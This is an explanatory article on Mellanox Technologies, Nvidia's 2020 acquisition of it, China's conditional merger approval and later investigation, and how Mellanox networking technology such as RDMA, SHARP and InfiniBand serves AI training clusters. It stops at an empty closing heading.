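# Mellanox, Nvidia's 2020 acquisition of it, and China's antitrust investigation

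## Mellanox from its founding to its sale to Nvidia, 1999–2020

Mellanox Technologies was an Israeli company that made high-speed network cards, switches and cables for connecting computers in data centres. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, bought it in April 2020 for about $6.9 billion. Both companies sold to Chinese customers, so the purchase needed approval from China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which reviews mergers and enforces antitrust law. SAMR approved it on conditions that bind Nvidia after the sale, and has been investigating since December 2024 whether Nvidia broke them.

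### Processors and networks in a data centre

A server's central processor (CPU) can carry out any kind of operation. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has a narrower range but does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits scientific simulation and AI, which both need huge amounts of basic arithmetic. A GPU accelerator is a GPU that takes over this arithmetic from a server's CPU. Nvidia had almost no competition in GPU accelerators even before it bought Mellanox. When the European Commission examined the merger in *Case M.9424* (2019), every customer that answered its question about past orders had bought the GPUs for all its accelerated data centres from Nvidia between 2017 and 2019.

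A cluster is a group of servers that share a network and work on one task. Each server has a network adapter, a card that sends and receives its data. Cables connect the adapters to switches, which pass each message on to the right server. Buyers look mainly at bandwidth, the amount of data the network can move in a given time, and latency, the time a packet takes to cross it. Latency matters most when servers must constantly exchange partial results, because processors are idle while they wait for data.

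Adapters and switches also need a common set of rules, or standard, to communicate. Ethernet is the general-purpose standard and the most widely used. Many companies sell Ethernet equipment, so a customer can buy adapters from one and switches from another. InfiniBand is designed for low latency and high bandwidth between servers. Mellanox was its leading supplier, and customers almost always bought an InfiniBand network as a complete system. A large computer maker told the Commission that Ethernet was generally unsuitable for applications that needed low latency. The Commission accepted that view for the most demanding scientific computing and for training AI models, and treated Ethernet and InfiniBand networks as separate markets.

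### From one standard to a billion dollars in sales

Eyal Waldman founded Mellanox in 1999 in Yokneam, in northern Israel, with Michael Kagan, Shai Cohen and several other engineers. Waldman had worked on chip design at Intel from 1989 to 1993, according to The Wall Street Transcript (2012), and then co-founded Galileo Technology, another Israeli chip company, where he ran engineering. Some of Galileo's senior managers joined him at Mellanox.

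InfiniBand dates from 1999, the year Mellanox was founded. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and other large computer companies backed it as a common standard that might replace several older ways of connecting machines and their parts. Mellanox designed chips for it. In early 2002 the company raised $56 million from investors including Intel and IBM, in a round that valued it at $250 million, Globes' *Mellanox the Zionist* reported. Later that year Intel dropped its plans to sell InfiniBand chips and turned to PCI Express, a standard for connecting components inside a single computer. Microsoft also dropped its InfiniBand work, in favour of Ethernet.

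That could easily have put a start-up that depended on InfiniBand out of business. Supercomputer builders kept the standard in use because they would pay for low latency and had less reason to care what ordinary offices used. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers with InfiniBand and took third place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Between 2014 and mid-2016 InfiniBand was the most common type of network on that list. In a presentation to investors just before the sale, Mellanox (2020) said its InfiniBand equipment was in six of the ten fastest machines, including the top three.

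Intel returned to the field in 2012, when it bought the InfiniBand technology of QLogic, a smaller American supplier, and developed from it a rival network called Omni-Path. By 2019 several competitors were citing Omni-Path's failure to the European Commission as an example of how hard this market was to enter. Intel next tried to buy Mellanox.

Mellanox listed on Nasdaq in 2007 at $17 a share, which valued the company at $510 million, according to Globes' *Nvidia buys Mellanox for $6.9b*. It had begun as a chip designer, and by 2009 it was selling whole network systems. It widened its range further in February 2011, when it bought Voltaire, a maker of data-centre switches, for about $218 million. In 2016 it paid $811 million for EZchip, an Israeli designer of network processors (chips that handle data as it passes through a network), and two years later it launched the first product that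 combined EZchip's technology with its own.

Over the same period Mellanox moved into Ethernet, a much larger market than InfiniBand. Its ConnectX adapters could work with either standard, and it added a line of Ethernet switches named Spectrum. Its equipment also supported an Ethernet version of remote direct memory access (RDMA), one of the features that made InfiniBand fast. RDMA lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's operating system. This narrowed the latency gap between Ethernet and InfiniBand, but customers told the Commission in 2019 that Ethernet's latency was still too high for much high-end work.

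Mellanox's share price reached $120 in 2012, fell after a run of disappointing results, and stood between $44 and $51 in late 2017. Starboard Value, an American fund that buys stakes in companies and presses for changes, then built a stake of about 11%. It complained that Mellanox earned less on its sales than comparable companies and demanded a new board that excluded Waldman. Waldman answered that the cost cuts Starboard wanted would stifle growth. According to Globes, he looked likely for a while to lose control of the company. The two sides settled in June 2018, a month before shareholders were due to vote. Mellanox gave board seats to two Starboard nominees and accepted performance targets. If it missed them, Starboard could appoint another director.

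Mellanox reported an adjusted operating margin of 28.9% for 2019, up from 24.8% in 2018. Research and development spending rose from $360 million to $415 million, so the gain did not come from the cuts to research that Waldman had resisted. The margin improved because sales grew faster than costs. Revenue rose from $1,088.7 million in 2018, the first year it exceeded $1 billion, to $1,330.6 million in 2019. The company had about 2,700 employees in early 2019, most of them in Israel, according to Calcalist's *Nvidia Joins Bidding Race for Chipmaker Mellanox*. Its customers included Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, and in November 2019 Mellanox announced that Beijing's meteorological service had chosen its newest InfiniBand equipment for a supercomputer.

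### The bidding contest

The sale began with an unsolicited approach to Mellanox. The company described how the deal came about in a proxy statement, as companies must when they ask shareholders to vote on a merger. The first version, filed on 22 April 2019, identified the other bidders only by letter. Globes' *Seven cos in bidding war pushed up Mellanox's price* retold the history offer by offer. In August or September 2018, the chief executive of Party A, which had first made contact about a strategic partnership, suggested a price of $102 a share, 32.6% above the market price. Waldman replied that analysts' average target for the shares was already $109.50 but that he would take a formal offer to the board, and he received one the same day.

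The board then decided to look for other bidders. It approached Nvidia and Party B, which it thought could outbid Party A because of the antitrust position and how well their businesses fitted with Mellanox's. On 25 October the television network CNBC reported that Mellanox might be for sale. The share price jumped, and two more companies, Parties D and E, got in touch. Party C had briefly considered a deal and dropped out, and Party F did the same in February.

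The press soon named the main bidders. Hazani (2019), in *The Gap Between Nvidia and Intel's Mellanox Bid*, identified the first suitor as Xilinx, an American maker of programmable chips, and put Intel's last offer at $2.50 a share below Nvidia's. This is consistent with the proxy statement, in which Party A was the first suitor and Party B's last offer was $122.50, the same $2.50 below Nvidia's. Globes also listed Microsoft as a candidate, but no published price suggests that it bid, and Hazani named Nvidia, Intel and Xilinx as the three finalists. The table gives the offers per share as Globes reported them, with the bidders' names inferred from Hazani's account.

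| When | Party A (Xilinx) | Party B (Intel) | Party D | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2018 | $102 | | | |
| November 2018 | $104.50 | $107 | $102 | $105 |
| January 2019 | $106.60 | $110 | $104.50, partly in shares | $107 |
| Late February 2019 | $109.75, then $115, withdrawn the next day | $115 | | $115 |
| Early March 2019 | $121 | $117, $121, then $122.50 | | $115, then $125 |

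Nvidia was never the sole highest bidder until its final offer. In November it bid only after the board warned that it would otherwise be out of the process, and in early March it repeated its offer of $115 a share, although Party B had offered $117. Waldman then brought Party A back into the bidding at $121, which led Party B to raise its offer to $122.50, and told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that he would need to go above $120. The highest bidder would get exclusive negotiations. Huang offered $125, in an offer that expired the same day, and the board accepted.

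The companies signed the merger agreement on 10 March 2019 and announced it the next day. Nvidia would pay $125 in cash per share, or about $6.9 billion in all. This is usually described as a 14% premium, measured against the closing price on the last trading day before the announcement. By then the shares had risen 66% since the first rumours of a sale in October, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Nvidia agrees to acquire Mellanox in landmark $6.9B deal* (2019). Party A's first offer of $102 implies a market price of about $77 when the approaches began, and Nvidia paid more than 60% above that.

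The acquisition was by far Nvidia's largest, and the price came close to the $7.4 billion in cash that Nvidia held at the end of January 2019. In their announcement, the two companies argued that demand for computing was growing quickly while CPUs were improving more slowly than before, so data centres would rely more on accelerators and the networks between them. Huang wanted to design processors and networks together so that thousands of servers would work as one "giant datacenter-scale compute engine". Summit and Sierra, two US Department of Energy supercomputers that were then the fastest in the world, already combined Nvidia's GPUs with Mellanox's networks.

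A less flattering explanation was that Nvidia bought Mellanox in response to weak results. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $2.2 billion after forecasting $2.7 billion, partly because of weak sales to data centres (Fortune, 2019). Huang denied any connection and said that Nvidia had decided to "double down" on data centres, according to Calcalist's *Mellanox CEO*. His first talks with Waldman took place in October 2018, months before those results, which supports his denial. Networks have since become central to training large AI models, which spreads the work over thousands of GPUs.

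Investors had more doubts about regulatory approval than about the deal's rationale. On the day of the announcement, Mellanox's shares closed at $117.89, about 6% below the cash price Nvidia had offered. Taipei Times (2019) read the gap as a sign that the deal might not close, and named China as a possible obstacle because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and wanted a stronger domestic chip industry. The Algemeiner's *Nvidia Offers Bid for Israeli Chip Firm Mellanox* relayed a Calcalist report that Nvidia had a better chance than Intel of winning American and Chinese approval, because Intel and Mellanox together controlled the market for InfiniBand technology.

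### Clearances and closing

The United States was the first to complete its review. Companies there must notify the government of large mergers and wait while antitrust officials decide whether to object. The waiting period for the Mellanox deal expired on 23 May 2019, and the authorities imposed no conditions.

The European Commission did not automatically have jurisdiction over the merger, because Mellanox's sales in the EU were too small. In June 2019 Nvidia asked it to take over the review from Czechia, Germany and Hungary, which could each have examined the merger separately. After a formal notification on 14 November, the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions on 19 December. It took Mellanox's market position seriously, and rivals had told it that a competitive alternative to InfiniBand would take at least three years to launch. But Nvidia and Mellanox mostly sold products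 that customers used together, so the merger removed little direct competition between them. The Commission also concluded that they would be unable "to leverage their respective positions into neighboring markets" (quoted in HPCwire, 2019), for example by making customers who need Nvidia's GPUs take Mellanox's network as well.

Mexico approved the purchase in the same month, Bera reported for Reuters. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), Israel's consent was also necessary, and the European decision was the second to last. China's SAMR was the last to decide. It approved the purchase on 16 April 2020, 362 days after the first notification, and unlike the Commission, it attached conditions.

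Nvidia completed the acquisition on 27 April 2020. NVIDIA (2020), its filing on the closing, gave the price as approximately $7.0 billion; the more familiar figure of $6.9 billion comes from the announcement a year earlier. Mellanox became Nvidia's networking division, and Huang (2020), in *Letter From Jensen*, told employees that its name would remain as the company's networking brand. Nvidia later stopped using the name for new products. It had promised to keep Mellanox's operations in Israel for at least two years.

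The merger terms entitled Waldman to $31.5 million if Nvidia let him go within a year of closing. In *A Public Company Owes it to its Shareholders to Consider all Options*, Calcalist asked him how long he would stay, and he answered, "As long as it takes." He left in November 2020, seven months after the closing.

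## China's conditional approval of the purchase and its undisclosed terms

China's Anti-Monopoly Law covers mergers between foreign companies if they do enough business in China. Wei Shilin, a competition-law specialist in Beijing, told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that the duty to notify depends on the companies' size in the Chinese and international markets (Ni Hao, *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*). Under the thresholds that applied in 2019, merging companies had to notify SAMR if at least two of them each had annual sales in China above 400 million yuan (about $60 million) and their combined sales exceeded 10 billion yuan worldwide or 2 billion yuan in China. Nvidia and Mellanox therefore had to notify SAMR, even though one was American and the other Israeli.

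SAMR could not physically stop the sale of an Israeli company's shares abroad, but companies that merged without its approval would have put their Chinese business at risk, and Nvidia and Mellanox waited for its consent before closing. They also faced a deadline of 10 June 2020, the extended end date of their merger agreement.

### The review

The companies filed with SAMR on 24 April 2019, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025). Akin Gump dates the filing three days earlier, so it counts a review of 362 days rather than 359. SAMR did not accept the filing until 15 August, when the legal time limit began. Chinese law allowed a first phase of 30 days, a second of 90 and an extension of 60, so the review had to end by about 11 February 2020.

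On 9 February the companies withdrew their filing, and on 12 February SAMR accepted a new one. This restarted the review period and gave both sides more time to negotiate, so SAMR did not have to choose between prohibiting the merger and approving it on terms it thought too weak. The talks over conditions lasted many months. Nvidia and Mellanox submitted their final commitments on 10 April, and SAMR approved the purchase six days later. In announcing the approval, Nvidia said that only customary closing conditions remained (NVIDIA, 2020).

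Qualcomm, another American chip company, had given up its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after about 18 months without Chinese approval. Some industry experts had expected the Mellanox review to take longer than it did. SAMR did not explain its motives, but the law firm Akin Gump suggested three reasons why the review was quicker. In its view, SAMR was speeding up reviews in important industries during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Nvidia had a reason to make a generous offer early because long negotiations would have been difficult during the lockdown. The firm gave most weight to a third, political reason, which was that China wanted to show that it was a responsible country that welcomed international business.

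### SAMR's case against an unconditional merger

SAMR objected to conglomerate effects, the harm that can follow when one company becomes strong in several products that the same customers need. It was not concerned about direct competition between Nvidia and Mellanox. SAMR named three markets and gave the companies' shares as ranges, which Akin Gump reported.

| Market | Leading company | Share worldwide | Share in China |
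|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Specialised network interconnect equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

The second market includes InfiniBand. SAMR treated all three markets as worldwide but also considered the effect on China, where the companies' shares were higher in each.

EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* lists four things that SAMR thought the merged company could do. The simplest was to force customers to buy products together. Anyone building an AI cluster in China needed Nvidia's GPUs, because hardly anyone else sold a substitute. If Nvidia refused to sell them without Mellanox's network equipment, or charged more for them separately, other network suppliers would lose customers however good their products were. Nvidia could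 also make customers who needed InfiniBand buy its GPUs, which would make it harder for a new maker of accelerators to find its first buyers.

The merged company could also refuse to supply some customers, such as those that bought part of their system from a rival. More subtly, it could make its products work badly with other companies' equipment. GPUs and network adapters constantly pass data to each other, at speeds that depend on software and technical details their makers have to share. Nvidia could withhold those details from other network suppliers while still selling every product separately, and customers would see only that the rival equipment was slower.

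SAMR's remaining concern was that the merger could give Nvidia access to competitors' confidential information. A company developing an accelerator may have to show its plans to a network supplier before launch so that the two products work together from the start. After the merger, sharing those plans with Mellanox would mean sharing them with Nvidia, the company's strongest competitor. Network suppliers that worked with Nvidia on compatibility would have the same problem, because Nvidia would own their competitor Mellanox.

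SAMR disagreed with the European Commission, which had concluded that the companies could not use their strength in one market to gain ground in another. According to Akin Gump, SAMR has generally been more willing than other major antitrust authorities to object to mergers on these grounds. Mellanox's share of specialised networks was also about 25 percentage points higher in China than worldwide, which explains part of the disagreement.

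Bundling can be unprofitable even for a company with high market shares, because customers forced to buy equipment they don't want may stop buying the product they came for. That risk was small for Nvidia in China, where customers had almost no other supplier of GPU accelerators. SAMR also thought new competitors were unlikely to appear quickly, because they would first need to spend heavily on research and trial production.

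### The five published conditions

SAMR approved the merger on seven conditions, which Nvidia had offered as commitments. They became legally binding on Nvidia, Mellanox and the merged company. SAMR published five of them.

The first condition, which Ni quoted from the notice on SAMR's website, deals with bundling. When Nvidia sells GPU accelerators and Mellanox network equipment in China, it may not force customers to buy them together or attach other unreasonable terms. It may not stop customers from buying or using either product separately, and it may not give customers who do so worse service, higher prices or fewer software features. Without this last rule, Nvidia could easily get around a ban on compulsory bundles by offering a large enough discount for buying both.

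A second condition addresses the risk of refusal to supply. Nvidia must keep selling both companies' products in China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It must also let customers, distributors and computer makers buy and stockpile the products for up to one year. SAMR had never required merging companies to allow stockpiling, according to Akin Gump. The firm thought that customers were worried not only about Nvidia's behaviour but also that the US government might tighten its export controls, in which case they could draw on a stockpile for a while. The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs to China in 2022.

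The third condition requires Nvidia's GPU accelerators to keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's network equipment to keep working with other companies' accelerators. Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) adds that Mellanox had to give competitors information about new products within 90 days of offering them. This would fit the condition, because competitors need information about a product to make their equipment compatible with it. But neither Akin Gump nor EconoTimes mentions the 90-day limit, so it is less certain than the rest.

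The fourth condition concerns software that moves data around a cluster. In point-to-point communication, one processor sends data to another, while in collective communication a whole group takes part at once, for example to add up results that thousands of GPUs have calculated separately. Mellanox had already committed to keeping its software for both tasks open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change the code. Akin Gump describes a duty to "maintain" this commitment, and EconoTimes writes that the terms "preserved" Mellanox's obligations. Under the condition, Nvidia could no longer drop the commitment without breaking its promise to SAMR.

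Competitors can adapt their products to open code without Nvidia's help, which addresses the compatibility concern. Akin Gump believed this condition, like the stockpiling right, was also partly a precaution against American export controls. US export rules generally do not cover software freely available to the public, and Chinese users who already have the code can keep using it.

The fifth condition requires Nvidia to sign confidentiality agreements with makers of rival accelerators and network equipment, store their information separately and train its staff to protect it. Nvidia must also keep its GPU accelerator staff separate from its network equipment staff and prevent the two groups from exchanging confidential information. Akin Gump thought this came close to making Nvidia run Mellanox as an independent business, which SAMR had not formally required.

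Nvidia bought Mellanox to design processors and networks together, which complete separation would make difficult. The condition makes more sense if it separates only the staff who handle competitors' information, but Akin Gump describes a broader separation.

### Foreign law and the six-year term

The supply condition could conflict with American law, since Nvidia cannot legally sell its Chinese customers a GPU that the United States forbids it to sell to China. A clause excusing Nvidia from sales forbidden by foreign law would remove the conflict, but neither Akin Gump nor EconoTimes mentions one in its summary of the decision. The published conditions probably contain no explicit exception, because Akin Gump paid particular attention to export controls and would have had good reason to point one out. One of the confidential conditions might contain an exception, and SAMR could also interpret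 the word "reasonable" to exclude sales that another government forbids.

The conditions last at least six years, and Nvidia could not ask SAMR to remove any of them before April 2026. After that date, they remain binding until Nvidia applies to have them lifted and SAMR agrees, based on the state of competition in the market. This gives SAMR considerable power over Nvidia, since it is investigating whether the company broke the conditions and also decides how long they last.

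Six years was long by SAMR's standards. By Akin Gump's count, it had approved 21 mergers with conditions in the previous five years, and the conditions lasted two to five years in 18 of them. Two other mergers had ten-year terms, including Broadcom's purchase of Brocade, which also involved chips and networking. Akin Gump attributed the longer terms in this industry to the time new competitors need to develop products.

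### The two confidential conditions

In the published decision, SAMR replaced two of the seven conditions with the words "confidential information". According to Akin Gump, neither SAMR nor the Commerce Ministry, which reviewed mergers before it, had ever published a redacted decision. The firm assumed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputer customers probably had military connections. It also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that SAMR had wanted Nvidia and Mellanox to keep their research and development separate.

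On 2 December 2026, as the US Congress was questioning Nvidia about its business in China, two House committees interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, described part of the testimony afterwards in a statement, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). He said Teter had revealed a "secret agreement" between Nvidia and the Chinese Communist Party, under which Nvidia had promised not to move "critical technology" to the United States. Moolenaar called the promise a condition of the Mellanox acquisition.

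Moolenaar did not say what technology the promise covered, where it had to stay or whether the promise still applied. Nvidia declined to comment and SAMR did not immediately respond, according to Reuters' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the promise was one of the two confidential conditions.

The next day Jensen Huang testified at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, where Senator Jim Banks read him Moolenaar's statement. Huang replied, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement," according to *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America* (Shalev, 2026). He said Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where it had about 2,500 people at the time of the purchase and has about 7,000 now. *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox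 Deal* (Kim, 2026) adds that Nvidia had also intended to expand there.

Huang confirmed that an agreement existed but did not describe its terms. His explanation is plausible given Nvidia's own plans. The company had already promised to keep Mellanox's operations in Israel for at least two years, and it has since expanded them, so a promise not to move technology to the United States might have required little change to those plans. But this does not explain why China would want the promise.

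Export controls are the most likely reason. Trade experts told CBS News that the promise prevented Nvidia from moving Mellanox's production to the United States, where the American authorities would have had more control over what reached China, according to Raw Story's *'Secret agreement' comes into view after Trump pal grilled by furious lawmakers* (2026). American rules can also apply to goods made abroad with American technology, so they could still have covered Mellanox equipment made in another country, but they could have been harder to apply. The experts were talking about production and Huang about engineers, and Moolenaar's phrase "critical technology" could mean either or both.

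CBS reported on 7 December that Nvidia had not told investors about the agreement for more than three years. It also linked the agreement to purchases of Nvidia's chips by Chinese state-controlled companies. That link fits the supply condition, which SAMR published in 2020, better than it fits a promise about where technology would stay. The phrase "secret agreement" can mislead if it refers to all the commitments, because five of the seven were public from the day of the decision.

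Raw Story's account of the CBS report described the promise as one of the two hidden conditions and cited Moolenaar's statement. But Moolenaar did not mention SAMR's decision or its confidential conditions. The same day, EconoTimes called the promise a separate agreement and noted that nobody had identified the two conditions. The CBS report therefore does not settle the question that Reuters left open.

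There are good reasons to think Raw Story is right. Moolenaar called the promise a condition of the acquisition, and SAMR was the Chinese authority that set such conditions. The promise is not among the five conditions that SAMR published. It would also protect Chinese customers from future American restrictions, which Akin Gump saw as the purpose of the stockpiling right and the open-source condition. But the two governments could also have been referring to a promise made through another channel. Moolenaar named the Communist Party as the other side, and Nvidia could have given a separate assurance outside SAMR's decision.

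If the promise is one of the two conditions, the public has known since April 2020 that it existed, though not what it was, and Huang's "non-public" is a fair description. If it was a separate agreement, Nvidia kept even its existence from the public, and Moolenaar's word, "secret", is more accurate. The distinction also affects whether the promise still applies. A SAMR condition would bind Nvidia until SAMR lifted it, whereas a separate agreement could have ended at any time. *House lawmakers release transcript of Nvidia general counsel Tim Teter interview* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the House committees released a 183-page transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December.

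## What Mellanox technology does in AI clusters

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own batch of examples and computes gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs then combine their gradients so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. They cannot start the next step until they have the combined result, so a slow network leaves thousands of expensive GPUs idle.

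### Why training waits for the network

Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring, and each GPU divides its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that piece and passes the sum on. After one circuit, each GPU holds the finished total for one piece. The GPUs then pass the finished pieces round the ring until every GPU has all of them.

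In an all-reduce across N GPUs with S bytes of gradients, each GPU sends 2S × (N − 1)/N bytes. In a large cluster that is almost 2S, so the all-reduce takes about 2S/B seconds, where B is the bandwidth of each GPU's network connection in bytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has 140 gigabytes (GB) of gradients. A connection of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 50 GB per second, so the all-reduce takes about 5.6 seconds. At 100 Gb/s it takes about 22.4 seconds.

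Adding GPUs makes the problem worse. Suppose the computation in each step takes 20 seconds and a company quadruples its GPUs without changing the total work. The computation now takes 5 seconds, but the all-reduce takes as long as before. At 400 Gb/s, the whole step falls from 25.6 to 10.6 seconds, so four times as many GPUs give 2.4 times the speed. At 100 Gb/s, they give only 1.5 times.

Real training is more efficient than this example. A GPU computes the gradients for the model's last layers first and can send them while it works back through the earlier ones, so part of the transfer adds no time. The example also gives every GPU a full copy of the model, but 140 GB of parameters would not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2022. Engineers therefore split each copy of a large model among several GPUs, which is called sharding. If eight GPUs share a copy equally,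 each has 17.5 GB of gradients to combine with those from the GPUs that hold the same part of other copies, which takes 0.7 seconds at 400 Gb/s. But sharding also adds traffic, because the eight GPUs must exchange intermediate results many times within each step.

### Direct transfers between GPUs

In conventional networking, the operating system copies data from a program's memory into its own, divides it into packets and hands them to the network adapter. The receiving machine reverses these steps. At 400 Gb/s, this would take up much of a CPU's time.

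RDMA removes these copies. A program first registers a region of memory with the adapter and gives the other machine permission to use it. The sending adapter then reads the data straight from memory, and the receiving adapter writes it straight to its destination. RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) carries the same operations in Ethernet packets.

With basic RDMA, an adapter normally reads from the CPU's memory, so the gradients in an AI cluster must first be copied there from the GPU's memory. Nvidia introduced GPUDirect RDMA in 2013 to let an adapter read and write GPU memory directly. Mellanox's adapters supported it, so the two companies' products worked closely together well before the purchase. Other companies' adapters need similar access to Nvidia's GPUs, which is one reason SAMR's compatibility condition matters to those companies.

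### Adding up gradients inside the network

In a ring, the GPUs do all the adding and the switches only pass data along. Mellanox developed a way for the switches to do the adding, called SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol). Each GPU sends its gradients to the nearest switch, which adds the gradients it receives and sends the sum to a switch at the next level. The top switch computes the total and sends it back down to every GPU.

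Each GPU now sends S bytes and receives S bytes, half as much as in the ring. Because a link can carry data in both directions at once, the all-reduce in the example takes about 2.8 seconds at 400 Gb/s instead of 5.6. This assumes the switches can add numbers as fast as the links deliver them.

SHARP also reduces delay. A ring of 1,024 GPUs needs 2,046 transfers one after another, while data in a hierarchy of switches passes through only a few levels each way. The difference hardly matters when the GPUs exchange 140 GB of gradients, but it can account for most of the time when they exchange small messages.

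### Routing and congestion

A large cluster has many parallel paths between any two servers. An ordinary Ethernet switch usually chooses one by applying a formula to the addresses in each packet, so all the packets in one stream take the same path and arrive in order. This spreads the load evenly when there are thousands of small streams. AI training produces a few very large ones, and two of them can easily end up sharing a link, each with half the bandwidth, while another link is unused. Since every GPU in a ring waits for its neighbour, one such collision could lengthen the 5.6-second all-reduce to 11.2 seconds for the whole cluster.

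Adaptive routing avoids this by letting the switch send each packet along the least busy path. The packets may then arrive out of order, so the receiving adapter must put each one in its correct place in memory. The switch and adapter therefore have to work together, which gives an advantage to a company that designs both.

Better routing doesn't help when many GPUs send data to the same destination at once, because the last link is full whichever path the packets take. In InfiniBand, a device transmits only when the next one has confirmed it has room, so switches don't have to drop packets when they fill up. Ordinary Ethernet switches drop packets when full, and early RoCE adapters responded to one lost packet by resending everything after it. Operators can have Ethernet switches send pause signals instead, but the pauses can spread backwards and hold up unrelated traffic. Congestion control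 acts earlier. A switch marks packets when its queue starts to grow, the receiver notifies the sender, and the sender slows down.

### Data processing units

A DPU is a network adapter with its own processors. It does little to speed up an all-reduce, but it takes over work that would otherwise occupy the server's CPU, such as encrypting data, managing storage and keeping one cloud customer's traffic apart from another's. Running this work on separate processors also improves security, because an intruder who takes over the server does not automatically control the DPU.

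Nvidia has since found more uses for BlueField, the DPU line it acquired with Mellanox. BlueField-4 runs a storage system for the working data AI models keep while answering requests, which NVIDIA (2026) listed among its highlights for the quarter to January 2026. It also runs Sentry, a tool that monitors AI agents and, within milliseconds, stops any that exceed their permissions, according to Chinese news agency Cailian Press's account of Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call.

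### Product lines and NVLink

Four of the product lines in Nvidia's current clusters come from Mellanox. NVLink, which connects nearby GPUs, is Nvidia's own technology. Nvidia announced it in 2014 and first sold it in 2016, before it acquired Mellanox.

| Product line | Function | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | InfiniBand switches, with adaptive routing and SHARP | Mellanox |
| Spectrum-X | Ethernet switches and matching adapters, with adaptive routing and congestion control for AI | Spectrum switches from Mellanox; Nvidia launched the combined system in 2023 |
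| ConnectX | Network adapters for InfiniBand and Ethernet, with RDMA | Mellanox |
| BlueField | DPUs | Mellanox |
| NVLink | Links between GPUs in one server or rack | Nvidia |

NVLink is much faster than the network between servers but covers a shorter distance. In Nvidia's Blackwell systems, it joins up to 72 GPUs in a rack and gives each GPU 900 GB/s in each direction, 18 times as much as a 400 Gb/s network connection. The 140 GB all-reduce would take about 0.3 seconds within such a rack. A cluster of thousands of GPUs needs both, with NVLink inside each rack and InfiniBand or Ethernet between racks.

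Nvidia now develops its network adapters and switches as parts of one system. NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) listed a ConnectX-9 adapter, an NVLink switch and a Spectrum-X switch among the chips of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The same Spectrum-X switch can link separate data centres. Nvidia's NVLink switches have also used a version of SHARP, a Mellanox technology, since 2022.

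### Networking revenue and Mellanox's part in it

In May–July 2020, the first full quarter after the purchase, Mellanox contributed roughly $540 million, or about 14% of Nvidia's $3.87 billion revenue. Nvidia later reported networking as a category of its data-centre sales. The table combines figures from Nvidia's annual reports with its later quarterly results. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January.

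| Period | Networking revenue |
|---|---|
| 2019 (Mellanox before the purchase) | $1.3 billion |
| February 2022–January 2023 | $3.7 billion |
| February 2023–January 2024 | $8.6 billion |
| February 2024–January 2025 | $13.0 billion |
| February 2025–January 2026 | about $31 billion |
| February–April 2026 (three months) | $14.8 billion |

The last figure is more than twice what Nvidia paid for Mellanox, and NVIDIA reported it as a 199% rise on the year before. It made up about a fifth of data-centre revenue. In the same quarter, Nvidia started dividing data-centre sales by type of customer, and the new revenue tables in NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026) have no line for networking. NVIDIA announced data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for August–October 2026. If networking still made up a fifth of that, it brought in about $21 billion, but its share could have changed.

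This networking revenue includes sales of NVLink, which Mellanox did not create. Networking revenue rose 162% to $8.19 billion in August–October 2025, and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the increase to NVLink in the company's newest systems, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Nvidia does not regularly break down its networking revenue by product, but it has released a few partial figures.

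NVLink shipments exceeded $1 billion in February–April 2025, when networking revenue was about $5 billion, so at most four-fifths came from everything else. In the following quarter, Spectrum-X sales passed an annual rate of $10 billion, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2026 Earnings*. That is at least $2.5 billion a quarter, or about a third of the $7.3 billion networking total, before counting any InfiniBand. By autumn 2025, Nvidia's Ethernet was connecting roughly as many GPUs as its InfiniBand, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*. If the two also brought in similar revenue, the Mellanox lines accounted for well over half of the networking total in 2025. NVLink's share may have grown since then, although InfiniBand sales more than quadrupled in the year to April 2026.

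The fact that a product line came from Mellanox doesn't show that the acquisition caused its growth. Mellanox would have sold far more equipment during the AI boom even as an independent company, and Nvidia paid for the development of Spectrum-X. The Israeli operation is still central to the business. In its filing for February–April 2026, Nvidia reported about 5,900 employees in Israel and discussed them as part of the supply chain for its networking products.

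### InfiniBand against Ethernet

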